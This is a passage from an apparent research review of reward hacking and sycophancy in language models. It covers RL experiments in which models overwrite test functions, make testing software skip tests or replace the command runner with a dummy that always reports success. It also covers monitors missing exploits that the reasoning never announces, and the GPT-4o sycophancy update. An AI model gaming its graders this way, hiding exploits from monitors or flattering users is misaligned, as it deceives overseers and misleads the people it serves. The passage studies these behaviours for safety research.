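The difference probably comes from the tasks and rewards. Hu and colleagues used very hard competition problems and gave the main reward only if every test passed. Beigi and colleagues' model solved almost half of its problems honestly at its peak, and it spent a long period writing programs that only partly worked. Their reward appears to have given partial credit, which would have kept some signal in most groups and given the model more time to come across an exploit.

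### Smaller models with simpler exploits

Models well below 7 billion parameters have learned other exploits. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) report in *Steering RL Training* that Qwen3-4B learned, in every run they observed, to overwrite the function that tests its solutions. They neither told the model about this exploit nor trained it on examples. The model learned the exploit in about 80 to 100 training steps and then used it 79% of the time. Deng and colleagues also found that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters exploited simple coding loopholes, and Prime Intellect's planted words spread in a model with 1 billion.

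The most direct comparison across sizes comes from games on a grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small environments built in 2017 to study unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning. The model sees a grid of characters and moves its own symbol one square at a time. The prompt lists the possible moves but does not explain the goal or the reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, models of every size performed very poorly in both environments with a flawed reward.

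In the Boat Race environment, the proxy reward counts arrow tiles that the boat crosses in the right direction, while the true reward measures progress around the track. Models of all four sizes learned to move the boat repeatedly onto one arrow tile and back off it. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters got a proxy reward of about 22 this way and a true reward near zero, whereas completing laps would have given them a true reward of nearly 50. This exploit shows no sign of a size threshold between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

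But the loop was not clearly the better strategy, even on the proxy reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao did not train on the game, completed laps and earned about 24 on the proxy and 48 on the true reward. A switch from these laps to the loop would not show that the rewards are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the proxy reward does not rise. The small models apparently never tried a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, in which a language model is competent enough to find the nearest reward at once and training reinforces that behaviour before the model has tried much else.

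The Absent Supervisor environment is a clearer case of reward hacking. A short route to the goal crosses a hazardous tile. The true reward always includes a penalty for crossing it, but the proxy reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. Models of every size learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. At 7 billion parameters, two of the three runs reached about 25 on the proxy reward and 10 on the true reward, and the third stalled. At 14 billion, the rewards were about 40 and 25. The larger model was better at reaching the goal, but the gap between the rewards was still about 15 points.

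Çağatan and Zhao stopped their 14-billion-parameter runs in these two environments soon after 100 steps because of the cost, before the results had settled. They also tried several remedies, including prompts that encouraged exploration and a training method that assigns credit to individual moves, but none led the models to the safe strategy.

Greater capability sometimes helped a model avoid a bad strategy. In an environment bounded by water, most models learned to walk straight into it because drowning quickly brought a smaller penalty than wandering. Only one run, at 14 billion parameters, learned to go to the goal instead.

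### A threshold for each exploit

These results make more sense if each exploit has its own threshold, which also depends on the training budget. The next table lists exploits that models learned through reinforcement learning, without first being trained on synthetic documents or demonstrations of cheating.

| Exploit | What the model has to do | A model that learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a secretly rewarded word | Write one word | Llama 3.2 1B (Prime Intellect) |
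| Collect the same reward repeatedly | Alternate between two moves | Qwen2.5 1.5B (Çağatan and Zhao) |
| Change a puzzle's target | Replace one number with a sum it has already worked out | Qwen2.5 3B (Khalifa and colleagues) |
| Overwrite the test function | Write a new function that accepts the solution | Qwen3 4B (*Steering RL Training*) |
| Trick or bypass the testing software | Use details of how the software compares answers, reports failures or exits | Qwen2.5 7B (Beigi and colleagues) |

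The steady increase in size down the table partly reflects which models the researchers happened to choose. They did not look for the smallest model that could learn each exploit, and the tasks and rewards also differ. A larger model can also fail where a smaller one succeeds, as happened with the Qwen2.5 models in Countdown.

Gradual improvement with size could create a sharp threshold for one exploit and none for another. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting each step of an exploit right at 1.5 billion parameters, 40% at 7 billion and 50% at 14 billion. A one-step exploit then starts at those same rates and spreads quickly at every size. An exploit with five independent steps starts at about 0.03%, 1% and 3%. Under the square-root formula, with the constant from "forgotten", the five-step exploit would reach half of all rollouts after about 195 training steps in the smallest model,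 34 in the middle one and 19 in the largest.

Training these imaginary models for 100 steps would show a threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for the longer exploit, but training them for 200 steps would show none. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can make exploitation start earlier, so a threshold may also depend on how many attempts the trainer samples at each step.

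Every model found the tile loop without help, so prior knowledge would make little difference there. It could, however, lower the threshold for an exploit that depends on obscure details of testing software.

Some exploits may still be beyond small models even after fine-tuning on other exploits. EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. Qwen3 4B failed to find many of these, and the researchers judged it not capable enough to study further. Unwillingness is an unlikely explanation, since the examples had given it plenty of practice at cheating. But the test required models to find new kinds of exploit on their own, and Qwen3 4B might still have managed some of them if someone had told it what to do.

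## Models of similar ability that differ in readiness to exploit

In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally good at finding exploits but used them at very different rates. After training on 13 kinds of exploit, each model found about 35% of exploits of 13 new kinds when the prompt asked it to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

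The problems came from a testbed of about 750 coding tasks and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind of exploit has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether a solution is correct. Some exploits are trivial, such as putting a particular phrase in a comment. Others are hard for open models, such as altering the inputs the grader later uses to compute the expected answers. EleutherAI did not tell the models which exploit would work, but each problem includes a hint from which a model could in principle deduce it. The hint is disguised as a specification, log or error message.

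### Asked and unasked

A model asked to look for exploits is very likely to try, so the 35% mainly measures how often attempts succeed. If attempts succeed equally often without the request, GPT-OSS tried on about 71% of the problems (25/35) and Qwen on fewer than 14% (5/35). Ability can't explain that difference, because the two models did equally well when asked. Size can't explain it either, because Qwen tried less often but is the larger model. Qwen 3 32B uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for every token, while GPT-OSS 20B, according to OpenAI, uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion.

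The separation of ability from propensity is imperfect because the request also reveals that there is an exploit to find. Without it, a model might dismiss a suspicious log line as clutter. Matching averages can also hide differences in which exploits the models find, since Qwen's 35% might come mostly from exploits that take a deliberate search. Asking Qwen after each honest attempt whether the grader had a flaw would show how often it had noticed an exploit and not used it.

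EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. The researchers varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and gave the models second attempts with feedback on the first. The gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores still grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the incomplete tests missed. Exploitation increased faster only when the researchers explicitly asked the models to look for exploits.

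The fine-tuning results suggest a reason. Both families got better at finding new kinds of exploit when asked, but only GPT-OSS also became much more likely to use them unasked. EleutherAI suspects that learning to exploit one problem does not make a Qwen 3 model more likely to exploit others. If so, a model's readiness to exploit depends on both its starting rate of exploitation and how far each rewarded exploit generalises.

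### Quick to learn one exploit, slow to learn many

Qwen 3 models do not always learn slowly. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a Qwen3-4B model that learned to overwrite its test function in every run. Before training, it overwrote the function, or tried to, in only 0.09% of responses. Training sampled 256 responses per step, so at that initial rate an attempt occurred about once every four steps. By the end, the model overwrote the function in about 93% of responses, including 14% in which it also solved the problem correctly. The prompt gave the function's name but did not mention that the model could replace it.

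Wu and Tang (2026) report similar results with a similar exploit in *From Rebound to Remedy*. Their Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters ended up exploiting 79% of the time, and the one with 8 billion did so 75% of the time.

In both of these studies a single exploit worked on every problem, so each success reinforced nearly the same few lines of code. EleutherAI's testbed has about 29 problems for each kind of exploit, and a batch of 256 rollouts spread evenly over it would include only about ten for each kind. A model that learns each exploit separately would have to start from a low rate on each one and improve with a twenty-sixth of the rollouts, while a model that generalises, as GPT-OSS seems to, gets some benefit from every success. This probably explains part of the difference, but other factors may contribute, since EleutherAI's other mixes of exploits did not help much.

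Models that exploit equally often on their training task can differ on other tasks. After the same demonstrations and reinforcement learning on the game Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both exploited it almost every time. But on the HumanEval programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues found exploit-like code in 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions and 17% of Qwen3-8B's.

The ranking of model families also changes with the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text games and gave models a simulated file system to explore. The models, tested without further training, included GPT-OSS 120B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot AI. The first four rows show how often each model used the exploit at least once in a run of three games.

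| | GPT-OSS 120B | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden file containing the answer | 11% | 1.8% | 12% |
| Use a bug in the game's code | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 0% | 31.4% | 28.6% |
| Change what the opponent reads | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Games won, among those without an exploit | 48.3% | 55.3% | 51.5% |

Each model played every game in only five runs, so differences of a few points mean little. But GPT-OSS never read its opponent's instructions, while the other two models did so in about three runs out of ten, even though all three had similar records in honest play. Based on EleutherAI's results alone, we would have expected GPT-OSS to exploit the most. Qwen3.6-Plus is a later model than the ones EleutherAI used, which may explain some of the reversal, but GPT-OSS's rates also ranged from 0% to 44% across the four exploits.

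### Reinforcement learning alone

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders. They used no synthetic documents and never told the models that the exploits existed. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily.

During training, a curriculum encouraged the models to explore, and the researchers changed the mix of tasks as the models mastered some of them. A curriculum can raise an exploit's starting rate on hard tasks by letting the model practise on easier ones first. Without a comparison run, it is hard to say how much this one contributed. Yudelson and Ivanov have also heard that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without documents or hints. This report is second-hand, but if true, it would be another difference between model families.

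Kimi exploited less than GPT-OSS at the start and learned less during training. On one group of tasks, GPT-OSS learned to make the testing software skip every test, while Kimi never found an exploit. Some of this difference may not be due to readiness, because Yudelson and Ivanov had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi.

The two models also exploited in different ways. GPT-OSS usually reasoned about the problem, wrote something like "let's cheat", and then worked through possible exploits at length. It most often overwrote the tests or read the expected answers from a file. Kimi mostly special-cased the tests and never wrote that it was going to cheat, so a monitor that searched its reasoning for such statements would have missed its exploits.

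The researchers tried to design one group of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the program that runs the computer's commands with a dummy that always reports success.

On unfamiliar tasks, however, the trained models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. Sometimes that was enough, but at other times the model had misunderstood what the task rewarded. In a maze task, the model could have found the file containing the reward function by searching the file system. The few times it searched, it found the file and exploited the flaw successfully, so its exploitation rate there was low mostly because it seldom searched.

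Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of exploits and only a mild inclination to use them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, which is that the slight penalty for long responses in training could have discouraged a long search.

A less persistent model might still find an exploit if it gets more attempts. Roth and colleagues let models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models that used a hidden answer file often needed several games to find it, but once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. A test that gives each model one short attempt could therefore underestimate how much the model would exploit over a longer session.

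A different experiment suggests that reward hacking can teach a model more than a set of exploits. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave opposite accounts of what a grader rewards, then measured how far the copies' behaviour diverged in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences. The average shift was 33 percentage points for ordinary GPT-OSS 120B and 86 for a version with reward-hacking training. The two findings are compatible, because reward hacking may make a model follow a grader's preferences much more closely once it knows them without making it search much harder for flaws it doesn't know about.

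### Models from before reinforcement learning was routine

How a model is trained after pretraining may explain part of its readiness to exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the same architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, exploited 0.4–0.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, exploited 12–16% of the time. Pretraining data cannot explain this gap, since both models had the same data. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of it, because their later training differed in several ways.

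The results for Qwen 3, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 are harder to interpret because their developers had already trained them with reinforcement learning. An exploit that seems to come from pretraining might be one the model learned from a flawed grader during that earlier stage.

Wu and Tang avoided this problem in their main experiment by using Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B. Both belong to the last generation of models before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard part of training. Wu and Tang trained them on medium and hard programming problems. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the test function, but the prompt did not suggest doing so.

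From the first step, both models replaced the test function in many of their responses. Most replacements earned no reward, because they contained real checks that the model's own solution could not pass. After about ten steps, both models shifted towards trying to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, this time with lines that printed a message and checked nothing. Each model followed this pattern in all five of its runs. By the end, 99.9% of Phi-4-mini's test responses and 78.9% of Llama's contained an exploit.

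Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the model may have written test functions out of habit rather than to cheat. Programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a model trying to cheat would have little reason to include checks it could fail. On this reading, the model picked up the habit in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then removed the checks from the test functions.

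Whether the models returned to exploiting also depended on how well they could solve the problems without it. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept producing correct solutions and never went back to replacing the tests, while Llama solved fewer problems and did go back to replacing them. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each update brought the exploit back sooner in both models. A model family can therefore look more ready to exploit on a given set of tasks just because it is worse at them.

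### Discovered or recalled

In all of these studies, "not told" means that the researchers added no information about the exploits beyond what the prompt contained. The model may still have seen them in pretraining, and outsiders cannot check because the developers of Qwen, GPT-OSS, Kimi, Llama and Phi have not published their full pretraining data. Pretraining data with millions of programs and forum posts very likely includes examples of special-casing. Newer models may also have been trained on accounts of other models exploiting their tests. A reader commenting on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that this is plausible for Kimi K2.5 but unlikely for GPT-OSS.

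The source of an exploit matters for prediction, since developers can prepare for a known exploit much more easily than for a new one.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that a model can assemble a procedure that was not in its pretraining data. They generated all of the data for their small model, so they knew exactly what it contained. The model first learned to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter, under a length limit that was too short for applying rules one at a time on the harder problems. The model learned to combine rules, turning "bae" directly into "a". On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024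 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The pretraining data still mattered, because the model learned to combine rules much better if it had often seen several shortening steps in a row than if it had seen just as many scattered among other steps. If exploits work similarly, a model that has read a complete account of someone tampering with a test has an advantage over one that has read the same facts in separate places.

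Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B. They used meaningless symbols for logic gates, so the model could not rely on what it had read about logic, and taught it only to simplify circuits one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, it correctly used a shortcut on 7 of 9 test circuits, though its training had neither demonstrated nor required that shortcut.

The tasks also allowed reward hacking. In the letter task, the reward depended on the format and the final letter but not on whether each step followed the rules, so an answer with an illegal step could still earn full reward. Reinforcement learning kept illegal steps rare, apparently because they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. It would not suppress a reliable exploit in this way.

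An exploit can also begin as an accident. EleutherAI later trained GPT-OSS 20B with fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning and searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits at an early checkpoint and 16.7% of 192 at a later one. Most of the early exploits seemed to come from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploiting code. Reinforcement learning would still reward such code, even though the model had neither recalled the exploit nor set out to find one.

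Testing models on an exploit that nobody had written about when their pretraining data was collected could help separate recall from discovery. EleutherAI invented some of the flaws in its testbed, including a grader that skips every test if a comment contains a certain phrase. GPT-OSS 20B used that exploit once in about 10,000 attempts after barely any fine-tuning. Unless the testbed had leaked into its training data, the model must have taken the phrase from the hint in the problem. It could still have drawn on a general idea from pretraining, since many programs have hidden override switches.

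A fairer test would compare old and new exploits that are equally easy to carry out. Researchers already make similar comparisons for ordinary skills. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes a sharp fall in GPT-4's performance on medium and hard programming problems released after its training data ended, which suggests that it had memorised solutions to older ones. If a model often exploited an old flaw in some testing software but almost never exploited an equally simple one introduced after its data cutoff, that would suggest recall. Similar rates for both would suggest that it can work out an exploit from the code in front of it. Researchers should run the comparison before reinforcement learning, which can raise the rate of either exploit. According to the survey, training on human feedback also erases some of the usual signs that a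 model has memorised a text.

Flaws specific to one environment are useful for the same reason. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent learned to take a drug that made it hallucinate the Oracle beside it, and the reward function counted the hallucination as success. Earlier training methods had not uncovered this exploit. The agent received extra reward derived from a foundation model (a large pretrained model), which may have led it into rarer parts of the game. A NetHack guide could explain hallucination, but the flaw was in how this particular software checked for success, so the agent probably found it by playing.

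The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so researchers could search it for descriptions of every exploit that an Olmo model learns. However, finding a description would not prove that the model had relied on it, and a keyword search could miss a paraphrase.

Removing the descriptions and pretraining again would give stronger evidence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used this design to study a broader question. It trained models on about 550 billion tokens with and without text about AI, and the models trained on such text behaved worse. To test exploits the same way, researchers would remove discussions of reward hacking from one model's data, then measure both models' starting rates of exploitation and how soon each began to exploit during reinforcement learning. The filter would have to leave in the manuals that explain how testing software reports a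 failure, because a model needs them to write ordinary tests. A capable model might work out an exploit from those manuals alone.

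## Sycophancy: a tactic learned from text, and a sudden change in a deployed model

If developers removed every discussion of reward hacking from a model's pretraining data, the data would still contain a great deal of flattery, because people in novels, letters and online forums often agree with whoever they are talking to. Flattery also takes little skill, since a model that can write a fluent reply can usually write an agreeable one. When a model's score depends on people's approval, agreeing with them may score higher than correcting them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, call sycophancy a basic form of reward hacking.

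A base model that agrees with its user is not yet reward hacking, because nothing has rewarded it for agreeing. But any later training on approval starts from the model's existing rate of agreement, and in Li's work with planted words, training amplified common behaviours much faster than rare ones.

### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which tested whether models repeat a user's opinions. In each question, an invented user gives a short biography and a view, then asks the model to choose between two answers on a matter of opinion. One user, Alice, is a language researcher who disagrees with the claim that most recent work in part of her field is on the wrong track. She asks whether the model agrees with the claim. A model that ignored the biography would match the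 user's view about half the time.

Perez and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones matched the user's views far more often. This pattern was present even without training on human feedback, and the amount of such training made little difference. They thought the pattern was perhaps to be expected, because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

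The result surprised the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who did not see why a base model, which only continues a transcript, would predict an "Assistant" that agrees so strongly with the user. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's models on the questions about language research. The base model davinci matched the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, and agreement did not grow with size. Two later models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions were clearly sycophantic. Leo Gao of OpenAI then ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and got 56.7%.

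Readers suggested several reasons for the conflict. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the sycophantic answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. These measures can differ widely, because a model that gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 100% on the first and 55% on the second. But nostalgebraist got very similar results after switching to the first measure. Anthropic's prompts also ended with the words "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding them raised davinci to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002 to 52.6%. Perez ruled out another suggestion, that Anthropic had first trained its "base" models to imitate a polite assistant.

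The most likely remaining explanation is that the two companies trained their models on different text. Google's PaLM base models behaved more like Anthropic's. Wei and colleagues report that sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter one, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model. They suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's view. Agreeing with a user may therefore take some ability when the model has to infer what the user thinks, and part of the rise with size could reflect better comprehension rather than a stronger tendency to agree.

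### What newer base models do

More recent base models also favour the user's opinion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the opinion test on three model families whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the user's view.

| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
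|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

The base models scored about 72%, well above GPT-4's base model, though they are surely far smaller. Some of the difference may come from the method, since Yang and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers and dropped unclear ones. Newer pretraining data may also contain more conversations with chatbots.

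Preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people or other models preferred, had less effect on sycophancy than is often assumed. Across this test and two others, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test came afterwards, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Human approval could still have influenced the models indirectly, because more advanced models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

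Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly samples of training data activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. Pretraining text scored lowest in every family, and almost none of about 10,000 samples were in the highest-scoring 2.5%. This is some evidence that pretraining text is not full of flattery, although most web pages are not conversations, and even a tiny share of trillions of tokens is a lot of text.

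Much of the dispute concerns two different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five families, sometimes including a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in the prompt. Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Perez and Wei had measured this kind of agreement. However, a sentence that only mentioned option B had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so a good part of this apparent deference comes from just seeing the letter.

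In other runs, the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their weakly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. The tendency to give way to objections therefore seems to come mainly from training after pretraining.

Counting changed answers can hide how much a claim influences a model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues define a model's lead as the logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by that of the answer the claim suggests. They call the amount by which the claim reduces this lead the push. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, for a lead of 1.1. After further training,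 the probabilities are 95% and 1%, for a lead of 4.6. The same push of 2 changes the model's answer before the further training but not after it. In the models they tested, later training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, which can make a model look less sycophantic than it is.

They also ran larger versions of two families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and the push persisted at every size. This kind of sycophancy shows no sign of a capacity threshold in that range.

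### Two hundred ordinary examples

Whether a base model or its tuned version appears more sycophantic can depend on the format of the test. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave base models questions laid out as chats, with hints towards a wrong answer. Four of the five base models switched to the wrong answer less than 4% as many times as their tuned versions. They concluded that later training largely shapes how susceptible models are to such hints.

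Three of them revised that view in October. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out that most of the base models could hardly answer questions correctly in the chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When the same questions appeared as plain text, base models often followed the hints, and in four of six families the tuned model followed them less than the base model did. A single wording can also strongly favour whichever option comes first, so *Alignment Pretraining* averages its base-model results over several prompts and both answer orders.

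Gupta, Zhang and Jin then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a hint or rewarded agreement. Afterwards, the model followed hints in the chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code raised the rate to about the same level. The training may have done little more than teach the model to answer questions in that format, which revealed an existing tendency to follow hints.

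That is a clear case of a transition driven by elicitation, and a prompt could produce part of the effect without any training. Adding eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised the base model's rate of following hints from 22% to 69%, on questions where a tuned model had followed the hints.

Reinforcement learning then added to the effect. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints moved the final model more than the version from just before reinforcement learning. The training used verifiable rewards, as with OLMo 3, so rewards other than approval can also make a model more sycophantic.

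### When approval favours agreement

People reward agreement less consistently than the usual explanation of sycophancy assumes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human votes between pairs of responses. The share of pairs won by the more agreeable response exceeded the share won by the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference for agreement was also harmless, because the user's claim was valid.

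The results differ for mistaken claims about morals and relationships. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts, the margin for such claims was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. Among annotators in five countries who compared responses for a study of diverse values, it was 2.3 points against. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suspect that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, since they may share the misconception. Thumbs-up votes in a chatbot also come from the person who wrote the prompt.

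Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models, trained on human preferences, on prompts that stated a false belief. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the belief scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. They then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Stronger optimisation can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether the reward model scores agreement or correction higher.

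### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user votes probably amplified the shift. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality.

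The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. But such a test relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which overlap heavily with the new reward. A model that had learned to win votes would therefore do well on it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

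The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI watched their feedback and other early signs over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, though the company does not say when the first complaints arrived. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

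### A threshold in the reward

The episode fits an elicitation-driven transition fairly well. OpenAI changed the reward, announced no jump in capacity, and already associated the behaviour with the model. The effect of the new system prompt also suggests that the sycophancy depended partly on context.

A small change in how a developer weights rewards can be enough to reverse the direction of training. Suppose that a sycophantic response scores 0.2 less than an honest one on the primary reward and 0.5 more on user votes. If votes have a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the sycophantic response is ahead by

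D = 0.5w − 0.2(1 − w)

D is negative when w is below about 0.29 and positive above it. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the odds of sycophancy by exp(D/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.02, a model that starts sycophantic in 20% of responses ends at about 7% when w is 0.25 and about 70% when w is 0.35, even though its size and ability are the same in both cases.

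These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published the real ones, or said how long the training lasted or how often the model was sycophantic before and after. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and it does not describe a version trained with every change except the new votes, which would show how much the votes contributed. It is also unclear what the fresher data contained, or whether the update changed the model's abilities in unannounced ways.

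The sudden change users saw is weak evidence of a sudden change during training. Users went from one finished model to another within about a day, so even a slow, steady increase in sycophancy over the training run would have seemed sudden to them.

### How fast sycophancy grows

Bhattacharjee and colleagues directly measured how sycophancy grew in Llama 3.2 3B during reinforcement learning. Another language model graded the responses, so the scores are only a stand-in for users' approval. They chose 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make the grader favour agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama with grading instructions that promoted it and another with instructions that promoted its opposite. The instructions for supportiveness, for example, rewarded responses that validated the user's views.

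They then measured how often each copy agreed with a claim it should have questioned. The table shows how much more often the first group of copies did this than the second.

| Training step | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

From step 250, the difference grew by about a quarter of a percentage point every 100 steps, with no sudden rise at the measured steps. By the end, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, about 6 percentage points. The researchers chose these values to produce an effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

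Context had a larger effect than 1,000 steps of this training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, and by 21 points in GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. OpenAI's update had also changed memory, which can supply such details about the user. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

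Sycophancy can grow much faster when nearly every user rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. Some users wanted encouragement for plans such as theft or drug use, and the model learned to give it within a few rounds. Its agreement with users' political views started high and rose further, even for extreme views.

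In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved normally with almost everyone else. After such training, the models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests, so adding one of those tests to a release process might not catch a change like the one in GPT-4o.

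## Exploits by released models, and whether stronger models exploit more

OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o because none of them measured it. Researchers have since published several tests that measure exploitation by released models. In some of these tests, stronger models exploit less often, even though they usually know more exploits and are better at carrying them out. Other tests show that reinforcement learning, which makes models stronger, also makes them exploit more.

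### A gap that shrinks as models improve

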